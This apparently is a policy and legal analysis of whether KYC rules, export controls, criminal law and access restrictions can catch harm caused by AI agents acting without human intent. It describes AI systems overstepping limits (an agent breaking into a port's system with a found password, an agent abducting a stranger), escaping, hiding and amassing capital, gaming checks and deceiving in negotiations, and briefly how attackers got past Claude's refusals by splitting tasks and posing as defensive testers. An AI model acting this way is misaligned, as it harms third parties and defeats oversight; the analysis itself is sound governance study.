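# Rules against AI misuse and harm that no human intends

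## The four instruments and the kinds of harm they may face

Governments and AI companies have four main instruments against AI misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require sellers to verify customers' identities before and during service. Export controls require permission to send listed goods or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Criminal law punishes people for harmful acts, whatever tool they use. Access restrictions are limits that a developer sets on who may use a model or which of its abilities they may use.

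AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they can do harm that nobody intended. Whether the four instruments apply to such harm depends on what triggers each one.

### How the instruments work

KYC rules come from banking, where they are used against money laundering. The most direct attempt to bring them to AI is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US rule for companies that rent out servers. A provider would have to verify the identity of any foreign person who opens or keeps an account, and make sure that its foreign resellers do the same. It would also have to report to the government when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The proposal responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers for theft and espionage, then moved quickly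 to new ones. Some commenters on an earlier outline predicted that such hackers would evade the checks. AGORA, a database of AI law and policy that collected the text in March 2025, lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed but neither enacted nor final. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a narrower duty, which took effect on 15 January 2026. To avoid a presumption of refusal, an exporter seeking to sell chips of the Nvidia H200 class to China must certify, among other things, that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

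The same bureau administers American export controls. A transfer triggers these controls, because a company needs a licence before it sends a listed item to a listed place, user or use. For AI, the most important items are advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that extends the licence duty to chips anywhere in the world. The duty applies if the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will serve a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip capacity, or upwards of 570 chips of the class in the January rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing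 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping buyers from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipment. The rule also removed a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Yet a few months earlier the government had used export controls against finished models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had disabled its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* traces this to a directive to suspend access by foreign nationals, so the trigger was the user's nationality. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

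Criminal law mostly applies after the event, when prosecutors bring a charge and a court tries it. A serious crime usually requires a forbidden act together with *mens rea*, the mental state, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, that the offence demands. American policy on AI crime relies on existing offences. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. It targets "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", as well as people who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose. In both cases, the offender is a person using AI as a tool.

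Developers impose access restrictions through terms of service, training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, filters on its use, and decisions about who may use it. One trigger is the developer's judgement, before release, that a model is too dangerous for the public. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Csernatoni and Pawlak, *When AI Agents Attack*, 2026). At first, only members of Project Glasswing, a consortium of organisations that maintain critical software, could use it; in June Anthropic admitted 150 more, in fifteen countries. The other trigger is suspicion about a particular account. From 8 July 2026 Anthropic could ask some users with flagged accounts for a selfie and a scan of a passport or driving licence, according to SC Media's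 *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The company presented this as a way to appeal and avoid outright suspension.

The instruments overlap. The January chip rule includes a KYC duty in an export licence, and the June directive took effect as an access restriction. This gives several chances to stop the same person, but it also raises the possibility of a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they all depend on the same condition. For example, two pumps in a flooded basement will both stop in a power cut if both run off the mains. For the four instruments, the condition in dispute is the human-bad-actor assumption, the premise that an identifiable person intends the harmful act.

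### The human's part in the harm

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a human approving each one. Most agents work in a loop: a language model drafts a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, uses it, checks the result and chooses the next step. Up to three parties are involved: the developer who built the model, the deployer who put the agent to use in a product or organisation, and the user who gives it tasks. When an agent causes harm, any of these parties may have intended it, or none of them may have.

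When a person directs an agent to do harm, this is clearly misuse, even if the person does little of the work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), humans chose the targets and built the framework that put Claude to work. They got past Claude's training to refuse such requests by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, wrote code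 to exploit their weaknesses, collected passwords, copied private data and sorted it by its intelligence value. It then documented the operation for later use.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The aim, however, was entirely human. The instruments could be applied because there were accounts to close, culprits with plain intent, and a foreign state of the sort that export controls target. Anthropic's safeguards did not keep the group out at the start. Over the ten days after detection, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

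The human share of such work can shrink further. In 2025 Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a thirty-two-step simulated intrusion, in a test from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute also found that the model struggled against a hardened and actively defended network, as Csernatoni and Pawlak note.

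An agent can also cause harm when its task is lawful. Suppose a freight company asks an agent to find out why its containers keep leaving one port late. The port's schedule sits behind a login. The agent finds a former contractor's password in an old email, enters the port's system, and runs so many queries that the berth-planning database stops working for a day. The company wanted an explanation and would have been appalled at the method. This is unintended agent harm, which is harm by an AI agent that no human instructed or wished it to do. It is also the behaviour of a misaligned system, one that pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and user did not want. Training partly explains this behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a result, and Csernatoni and Pawlak cite work by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which agents with flexible tools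 exploited loopholes and gamed the checks on them. Whether the intrusions that AI models carried out during testing in 2026 count as unintended agent harm depends on whether any human in fact instructed or wanted them.

Harm can be intended even when the user is innocent. Attackers can plant instructions in a web page or email for an agent to read, a technique known as prompt injection. A workplace agent that reads these instructions while gathering routine information may send passwords to an outside server. The attacker intended this, so it is misuse by a third party. Some unwanted results come from ordinary coding errors rather than misalignment. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that such an error had caused its Copilot assistant to summarise, for weeks, confidential emails that customers had set it not to touch.

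In the remaining kind of case, nobody directs the system. Imagine an agent that keeps running a small web shop after its owner dies. The shop's income still pays for the server and the model, so the agent keeps trading, and when sales fall it starts sending false invoices to old customers. No user is left to correct it or answer for it, and the companies that host it see only a customer who pays on time. A system might also reach this position by copying itself out of its developer's computers. Unlike the shop agent, which started with its owner's name and bank account, an escaped copy would have to get its own.

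Many cases fall between an agent with an attentive user and an agent with no user at all. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days, with about 17,000 people behind them, or nearly ninety agents per person on average. A person with that many agents can in principle answer for them, but can hardly follow what each one is doing.

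### Why misuse and misalignment shade into each other

A person can want an agent's task but not its method, or the method but not the result. Four imagined cases from the debate about AI autonomy, all set in 2028, show the many possible combinations of wanted and unwanted parts.

In one scenario, a financial firm trains a model to trade and tells it to use only the money allotted to it. The model stays within that limit, but it can also see much of the firm's internal data. Some of its most profitable strategies involve trading ahead of the firm's own customers and mining private conversations for inside information. Staff glance over the trades from time to time and notice nothing. The firm makes the profit it wanted without knowing that it has broken the law.

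In another case, a group wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. It asks an AI agent to work out how, keep the project secret, and present the plan before carrying it out. The agent proposes kidnapping an official. To test whether this would work, it rehearses on a stranger, using forged emails and hired drivers who believe they are helping with a surprise party. The stranger ends up locked in a room. The group, which doesn't know about the rehearsal, decides the plan is too risky, switches the agent off and erases the logs, so nobody is left who knows where the stranger is. The stranger's abduction is an accident in the course of misuse, because the group asked for secrecy but had no part in the decision to abduct the stranger.

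The other two cases start from an instruction to be autonomous. In one, laboratory testers checking for dangerous behaviour ask a half-trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. It succeeds without their noticing, and they record the attempt as a failure. Days later the copy escapes. It reasons that since most countries have banned autonomous AI, an autonomous AI must be malevolent, and it begins to hide and gather resources. In the other, the builders tell a system to choose its own goals. It earns money, pays them large dividends and consults them less and less, until it controls almost all the world's capital through a network of intermediaries.

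Each of these systems acts on an instruction, and the damage comes from loose wording, poor supervision and familiar technical faults, not from the system developing a will of its own. There is no dividing line here between misuse and misalignment. Being less of an agent also does not make a system less dangerous. The trading model, for example, can do damage even though it only trades.

The human-bad-actor assumption can be partly true, so it matters which part of it each instrument depends on. The trading firm is easy to identify but did not set out to break the law. The kidnappers had criminal intent, though for a different act. The laboratory's testers were trying to prevent harm and had stopped watching by the time it began. An instrument that requires only an identifiable customer may work in a case where one that requires a guilty mind does not.

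People disagree about whether KYC rules, export controls, criminal law and access restrictions would all fail when an agent goes beyond its instructions or a system runs with nobody directing it. Some think they would, because each depends on finding a human wrongdoer and in these cases there is none. Others hold that the law can almost always reach a responsible person or company, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Others point out that identity checks and limits on chips obstruct anyone who needs an account or computing power, human or not, whatever their motives. Another proposal would put duties directly on agents and their developers, so that less depends on finding a culprit.

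## The argument that the instruments would fail together

The argument is clearest for an honest company, such as the freight company whose agent entered a port's system with a former contractor's password. All four instruments miss it for much the same reason: it never set out to do anything they exist to stop. The company gives its true name when it rents servers. The chips in those servers stay in an American data centre, so no exporter needs a licence. Its account with the model's developer looks like thousands of others. After the break-in, a prosecutor finds nobody who meant to enter the port's system.

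KYC rules, export controls, criminal law and access restrictions may each work well against spies and fraudsters, and people who hold this view need not deny this. They worry that all four would fail at once if the harm came from an AI agent that nobody had told to cause it, rather than from a human wrongdoer.

### Five parts of the assumption

The human-bad-actor assumption combines five claims, and an agent can make some of them false while the others stay true.

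- A person stands behind the act. In a directed attack, somebody chose the victim. At the freight company somebody chose the task, but the agent came up with the break-in. Behind the web shop whose owner has died, there is no longer anybody at all.
- Someone can identify that person. An agent may hand parts of its work to other agents, and each handover puts another account or password between the act and a human name.
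- The person intends the harm or knows of it. The freight company's managers did neither.
- A penalty can deter the person. The threat of prison works on someone who is deciding whether to commit a crime. A user who does not foresee the break-in has no such decision to make.
- The person must pass a point where someone checks, such as opening an account or applying for a licence. An agent that goes wrong halfway through a task does so after its user has passed every check.

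### What the wording of each instrument relies on

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces a proposed American know-your-customer (KYC) rule for companies that rent out servers. Before opening an account, a provider would have to form a reasonable belief that it knows the "true identity of each customer" from abroad. A customer is an individual or organisation that contracts for an account, so the rule depends on there being a person behind the account whom the provider can identify. The procedure is the same for an honest foreign customer and a spy, whatever their intent, but the rule's stated purposes do involve intent, since they include preventing "foreign persons" from using American servers for malicious cyber activity.

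One definition in the rule fits the argument less well, because it counts models that could help evade human control through deception as dangerous. The drafters had evidently thought about systems escaping oversight, but they still proposed a duty to report on a foreign customer's training run.

Under the export controls described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a seller of advanced chips may need a licence if it has "knowledge" that a buyer will use them to train an AI model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in listed countries. Sellers may not "self-blind", or avoid finding out, and those who go ahead without permission risk civil or criminal penalties. The assumption here is that the buyer has a forbidden purpose and that the seller knows of it, fears the penalty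 and has to apply for a licence. A general suspicion that some agent will one day misbehave on the chips does not count as knowledge of a forbidden use.

The most recent American statement in criminal law is section 4 of the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors". It targets "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer, which describes a person with that purpose. The freight company used AI to explain why some containers were late, not to break into or damage a computer.

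Section 4 creates no new offence and does not narrow the statutes it lists, which include the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But it shows where the government expected the danger to come from. Section 3 of the same order deals with the models themselves. It sets up classified tests of their hacking abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this framework as authority for compulsory licences.

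Developers' access restrictions rely on similar premises. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme meant to put hacking abilities "in the right hands". Security workers who pass its vetting get a model that refuses fewer requests. This makes sense if the danger comes from the user, but if it comes from the AI agent, vetting may loosen the controls in the wrong place, because the most permissive model then acts on behalf of the most reputable customers. OpenAI still blocks some actions, such as stealing passwords, for most vetted users, and these blocks depend on what the model is doing rather than on who is asking.

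The table sets out which of the five parts each instrument relies on.

| Instrument | A person | Identification | Intent or knowledge | Deterrence | A checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC rules | Yes | Yes | No | Indirectly, through records for the police | Yes |
| Export controls | Yes | Yes | The seller's knowledge, in many cases | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal law | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
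| Access restrictions | Yes | Yes, for vetted users | Partly | Partly, through loss of the account | Yes |

All four instruments rely on an identifiable person, so the argument is strongest when an agent has no human behind it. The argument has to change for the freight company, because a KYC check would correctly name the customer but would not keep the agent out of the port's system. An instrument can therefore fail because there is no one to identify, or because identifying someone does not prevent the harm.

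### Rules that start from a human decision

Several scholars have reached a similar conclusion by studying how organisations and regulators assign responsibility. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) examine the methods companies use to trace a mistake, such as named approvers, logs of who authorised what, and an owner for each incident. They argue that these methods all "presuppose that a human decision sits at the origin" of any consequential action. That was true of older software, which followed a procedure designed by a person. An agent receives a goal and works out the procedure itself, so when it does damage, nobody has approved the particular step that caused it. The log records what the agent did but not why. A series of steps, each within the agent's permissions, can also add up to a result that nobody authorised.

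Agents are also hard to identify. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a survey of more than 900 executives and technical staff in which only 22 per cent of teams treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent relied on shared keys when agents logged in to one another. If five agents share a key, investigators can use the log to trace an action to the key, but not to the agent that used it.

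This is evidence about record-keeping inside companies, and courts or licensing offices may have other ways to find a responsible party. The costliest example in the paper, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, also does little to support the argument. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at $5.4 billion to $10 billion, but an automatic software update caused the outage, and the company that sent it is known.

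Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make this argument about regulation more broadly in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They studied British rules on online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU AI Act, and found that regulators had designed their methods "on the basis that humans are exercising control". Regulators normally hold a firm responsible because they assume it can foresee and control the risk. The AI supply chain splits up these abilities. A developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while users know what they are using it for but may never hear of those weaknesses.

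Firms also have an incentive to know little about what their agents do, because watching them closely produces evidence against the firm. The export rules counter this by forbidding sellers from deliberately avoiding information. Where a law depends on what someone knew and has no such ban, a firm can benefit from not knowing. Yet Reed and colleagues do not conclude that firms escape responsibility. Some of the duties they examined make a firm responsible for a result, whatever its AI did.

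On legal liability, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) come closest to the point in dispute in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. They note that British law often decides whether people are liable by what they expected, knew or intended when they acted. Someone who deploys an agent may not know or intend what it will do, and may lack information that the agent has at the time. They say this "could create an accountability loophole". They consider it unclear who, if anyone, would be legally responsible, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody would be.

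Two other papers extend the criticism to AI regulation in general. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), frameworks such as the EU AI Act suit systems whose outputs a human reviews, and fit badly with agents that take one consequential action after another. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that risk-based regulation mainly addresses foreseeable misuse and safety failures, and leaves out misalignment and autonomous behaviour that nobody planned. It bases this on a 2021 article, which predates today's agents. Many safety failures are also unintended, so on this account the rules can cover unintended harm if somebody foresaw it, which weakens the criticism somewhat.

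### An attempt to measure the gap

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) tried to measure how much existing rules cover. The 21 instruments in the study include laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and international declarations, among them the EU AI Act and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Franklin scored each instrument from 0 to 3 on each of 29 kinds of risk. A 0 means that the instrument does not address the risk, a 1 that it only mentions it, a 2 that it contains specific provisions, and a 3 that audits, penalties or other enforcement back those provisions. The average score was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight areas, 58 per cent of the results were 0 and only 2 per cent were 3.

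Some details support the argument. Monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide different aims, scored close to zero across the whole set. Autonomous agents did not fit cleanly under any of the 29 headings.

The comparison most relevant to the argument is evidence against it. Alignment and control had the highest average score of the eight areas, at 1.04, while security and conflict averaged 0.73. The EU AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict. One would expect the reverse if governments and companies had prepared for human attackers and overlooked misaligned systems. Coverage in the study was thin nearly everywhere, and voluntary company policies scored best in both areas.

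There are reasons not to rely heavily on any of these figures. One person gave all the scores, so nobody knows how far a second reader would agree, although Franklin published the reasoning behind them and invited challenges. The scale does not measure how well a provision is drafted. General criminal law, which applies to AI without mentioning it, would presumably score 0. The average is also a poor guide to whether the instruments would prevent a harm. If one law covered a risk fully, with enforcement, and the other 20 instruments did not cover it at all, the average for that risk would be 0.14, yet the one law might be enough.

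*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a pilot study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covers many more documents. The researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 governance documents. They chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers, though on only six documents. Risks from several agents interacting were among the least covered, while security weaknesses in AI systems were among the most. This is better evidence that rule-makers have neglected agents, but it still shows only which risks the documents discuss, not whether they prevent harm.

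### Why a shared premise matters

A calculation shows how much damage a shared premise can do. Its failure rates and the share of unintended harms are invented.

Suppose that a harm gets through only if all four instruments fail, that each instrument fails 10 per cent of the time against directed harm and 90 per cent against unintended harm, and that 10 per cent of harms are unintended. Each instrument then fails 18 per cent of the time overall (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). Someone who knew only this figure and assumed the failures were independent would expect all four to fail in about 0.1 per cent of cases (0.18⁴).

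The true figure is much higher. Even if the instruments fail independently within each kind of harm, the two kinds need separate sums. All four fail against directed harm with a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, and against unintended harm with a probability of 0.9⁴, or 0.6561. Weighting these by how common each kind is gives

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.6561 = 0.0657

or 6.6 per cent. That is more than 60 times the estimate based on independence, and unintended harm accounts for almost all of it.

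Each failure makes the next more likely. The first instrument has an 18 per cent chance of failing. If it fails, the chance that the harm is unintended rises from 10 to 50 per cent, so the second instrument has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the second fails too, the third has an 82 per cent chance of failing. If all three fail, the fourth has an 89 per cent chance of failing, so it adds little protection.

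A fifth instrument with the same weakness would therefore add little protection, reducing joint failure only from 6.6 to 5.9 per cent. Joint failure would fall to 2.2 per cent if one of the original four failed only 30 per cent of the time against unintended harm, while the other three still failed 90 per cent of the time. Outside the four instruments, Section 2 of the June executive order provides a safeguard without this shared weakness. It sets up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and neither a human intruder nor an AI agent can exploit a flaw once it is repaired.

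The argument does not depend on a large share of harm being unintended. If only 1 per cent of harms were unintended, the instruments would still fail together in 0.7 per cent of cases, about 50 times the rate expected if they failed independently. Real records show a much higher share, but they use a broader category of unintended harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses a language model to classify reports in the public AI Incident Database, finds that about half of them describe harm that somebody caused intentionally. An older classification in the database has 560 unintentional incidents and 416 intentional ones. Its definition of "unintentional" includes ordinary faults such as biased results, so most of the 560 may not involve an agent exceeding its instructions.

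The trend in reported incidents does not support the argument either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused mainly by humans. Reporting is voluntary, though, and people may be quicker to report a fraud than an AI agent's subtle mistake.

The gap between the two failure rates matters far more. Suppose the instruments were already poor at stopping people, and failed 60 per cent of the time against directed harm and 90 per cent against unintended harm. They would then fail together 18 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent if their failures were independent. The instruments would be bad, but their shared premise would explain little of the joint failure. This is a real possibility, since the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 got past Anthropic's safeguards.

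The argument therefore still needs proof that, in practice, all four instruments stop most directed harm but little unintended harm. None of the studies above measured either rate for any of the four. The wording of a rule shows whom its drafters had in mind, but that is not enough to predict whom the rule will stop. A KYC check meant for foreign hackers might also stop an AI agent that has no identity documents, and a law aimed at guilty people might still apply to the company that released an agent. If one instrument failed only 10 per cent of the time against both kinds of harm, joint failure in the invented example would drop from 6.6 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

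## The reply that a responsible person or company can be found

Courts have long held people and companies liable for harm they did not intend. If a delivery driver causes a crash at work, the injured person can sue the employer, even if the employer had told the driver to be careful. Some legal scholars think the same reasoning applies to AI agents. Nobody at the freight company wanted its agent to break into the port's system, but in their view a court can still treat the break-in as the company's act, because the company chose to use an agent, gave it a task and stood to gain from the result.

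If this reply is right, the assumption of a human bad actor does less damage than proponents of the joint failure argument think, because courts need to find a responsible person, who need not be malicious. The reply is strong for civil claims, in which one party sues another, usually for money, but much weaker for criminal law, one of the four instruments in dispute.

### Intent as a way of allocating blame

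*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, starts from the fact that judges cannot see into anyone's mind. Judges infer intent from what people do, and sometimes assign it to people who say they had none. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. Companies have no minds, but American courts convict them of crimes by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass, people count as intending a result if they knew it was substantially certain to follow, even if they did not want it.

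Gervais and Nay conclude that the law uses intent to allocate blame and risk, not to describe a state of mind, so it doesn't matter whether an AI agent "really" intends anything. They would leave the agent's legal status unchanged and treat the question of who must answer for its conduct separately. A court can treat what the agent did as intentional for one legal purpose, such as a negligence claim, and not for another, such as a criminal charge. In either case the agent owes nothing, and any liability falls on a person or a company.

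Contract law already works this way. American statutes on electronic commerce recognise contracts that software makes without human review, and the decision to use the software supplies the necessary intent. Gervais and Nay extend this reasoning to torts through *respondeat superior*, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The more discretion a company delegates, the more risk it takes on. The freight company could not escape liability just by arguing that its agent went too far, because it gave the agent a broad task and left the method open. It might still argue that breaking into a port's computer was not part of finding out why containers were late. Employers sometimes win with the same argument about human employees.

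### Standards that do not depend on intent

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reach a similar result from nearly the opposite premise, that today's agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do. They worry that where liability depends on intent, companies could escape it by handing work to software. Gervais and Nay think courts construct intent more readily than this premise implies, but the disagreement has little practical effect, because both pairs would hold the people behind the agent liable.

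Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume a program to intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts would then judge the people who design, maintain and use the program by an objective standard, usually how a reasonable person would have behaved, regardless of what they actually thought. A company could be liable for what an AI agent does on its behalf, for training or supervising the agent carelessly, or for hosting a program that foreseeably harms others. It could not lower its duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent, so software that does a trustee's work would have to meet a trustee's standard.

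Ayres and Balkin give the example of a language model that invents several crimes when a user asks for a list of someone's crimes. An American public figure who sues for defamation must normally show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, but a language model has no such state of mind. Ayres and Balkin would instead look at whether its designers took reasonable care, for example by testing the model and filtering its answers, much as a court does in a case about a faulty product design. A user who published the list without checking it could also be liable.

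American courts consider what a speaker actually thought partly because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes will say less. Ayres and Balkin would judge software by objective standards instead, because it has no liberty to protect and does not say less out of fear. Their argument is persuasive when the penalty is a payment, but it is much weaker when the penalty is prison, because a person would serve the sentence. The freight company's operations manager has the liberty that the requirement of a guilty mind protects. The two applications that Ayres and Balkin work out, defamation and copyright, are largely matters of civil law.

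### What prosecutors must prove under the American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the obvious federal statute for a break-in like the freight company's. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. Two other offences in the Act cover damage caused by intentional access without authorisation. One requires recklessness about the damage, and the other applies even if the intruder did not foresee any. The freight company's agent put the port's database out of action for a day, and a prosecutor might not have to show that anyone meant to do that, but would still have to show that someone meant to get in.

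*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Alston & Bird, works through three scenarios. The firm published it on 30 July, after OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test. At that time, no court had ruled on criminal liability under the Act for hacking that an AI agent carried out on its own.

In the first scenario, a user tells an agent to hack. The use of AI changes little here, because the user has the intent and the agent is the tool. When someone gets a child, or a person who does not understand what is going on, to commit a crime, criminal law has long treated the one giving the orders as the perpetrator. Gervais and Nay accept that courts could apply this "innocent agent" rule to simpler AI systems. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 would therefore gain nothing by pointing out that Claude did most of the work.

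The freight company fits the second scenario, in which a user sets a broad or vague goal and the agent breaks in to reach it. Alston & Bird expect the result to depend on whether unauthorised access was a sufficiently foreseeable consequence of the instructions. A court would have to decide whether choosing to deploy this agent in this way amounted to knowing participation in the intrusion. A conviction seems very unlikely if the company used an ordinary office assistant with no history of trying other people's passwords. Its position would be worse if it had picked a model famous for its hacking skill, given it access to years of old email and told it to get an answer whatever it took. Even then, the company could have foreseen the intrusion without intending it, just as someone who speeds through a village can foresee an accident without meaning to have one. Alston & Bird say only that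 courts may have to consider the point, not that a prosecutor would win.

In the third scenario, the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. Alston & Bird imagine a security agent that has permission to look for weaknesses in one defined network, but gets round its limits and enters a third party's system. The Act may forbid this kind of access, but criminal intent becomes much harder to prove. The firm assumes that the agent or model has done nothing similar before. An operator who ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly gave the agent excessive permissions would be in a worse position. Each publicised intrusion therefore makes it slightly harder for the next operator of the same model to claim surprise.

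A prosecutor might also try to charge the developer as an accomplice, but an accomplice must act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers from Just Security, illustrates this requirement with two cases about older businesses. Managers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, had adverts for prostitution edited to look lawful. They were convicted under a statute with a similar intent requirement, and went to prison or faced it. FedEx was charged with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. It had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A developer that sells a general-purpose model looks far more like FedEx. A more basic difficulty with unintended agent harm is that the developer can't have helped someone commit a crime if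 nobody committed one.

### Wilful blindness and recklessness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat defendants who deliberately avoided learning a crucial fact as if they had known it, so prosecutors can sometimes succeed without proving actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe the fact is very probably true and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manager who hears that the company's agent has repeatedly been found in suppliers' systems, and who then has the logs deleted unread, might well meet both conditions.

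The doctrine of wilful blindness partly answers the worry of Reed and colleagues that firms gain by knowing little about their agents. Gervais and Nay go further and suggest that a firm's refusal to stress-test an opaque system, when tests are available, may support an inference that it knew of the danger. However, the doctrine does not cover a company that never considered the matter, because *Global-Tech* distinguishes wilful blindness from carelessness. Another limit is that wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, whereas the main hacking offence requires intentional access.

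Recklessness is easier for a prosecutor to prove. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has shaped the criminal law of many American states, defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. For an AI agent, a court would examine the earlier decision to deploy it rather than the moment of the break-in. Gervais and Nay think this approach is promising because it punishes people for a choice they actually made.

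They ran two experiments to show what deployers can be expected to know. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the test environment kept breaking because of missing software, denied file permissions, blocked network ports and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. It finished more often when all four faults were active than when the faults were mild, because it gave up on the failing tools and started again with others. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a hundred software licences. They invented budget limits and claimed costs they did not have, although nothing in their instructions told them to deceive.

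Gervais and Nay argue that a company that uses such systems in finance or health care can hardly call the resulting harm an accident. The negotiation results support them fairly well, because a false statement about a budget is close to the misrepresentation that a victim might sue over. The server results support them less, because persistence at a lawful repair job does not show that an agent will use a stranger's password. A jury would also have to be sure that the freight company's managers actually knew of that danger. If they merely should have known, they were negligent, which is rarely enough for a serious crime.

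Just Security tests recklessness against three cases in which something other than a human did the damage:

- Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars. They said that executives had known of the design flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted the company.
- After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme, and who later pleaded guilty.
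- In *People v. Knoller*, two large dogs killed a woman in the hallway of a block of flats in California. Their owner had heard repeated warnings and seen about thirty earlier incidents, and still walked the dogs unmuzzled. A jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter. The state's Supreme Court later held that murder of this kind requires awareness of endangering another person's life, though not awareness that death is highly probable.

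Knoller could be convicted without proof of what the dogs intended, as the reply predicts. But she had been warned many times about those particular dogs. Just Security infers that a developer would probably have to ignore repeated and credible warnings of specific, serious harm before a prosecution could succeed, and rates the present risk for developers as low. The Tempe case shows another limit, because the person prosecutors held responsible had the least say over how the car was built.

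### Why a company's guilt usually depends on a human's

Under *New York Central v. United States* (1909), an American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In that case the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. The company doesn't need a guilty mind of its own, which may make it seem an easier target, but the employee must have committed the crime with the required state of mind.

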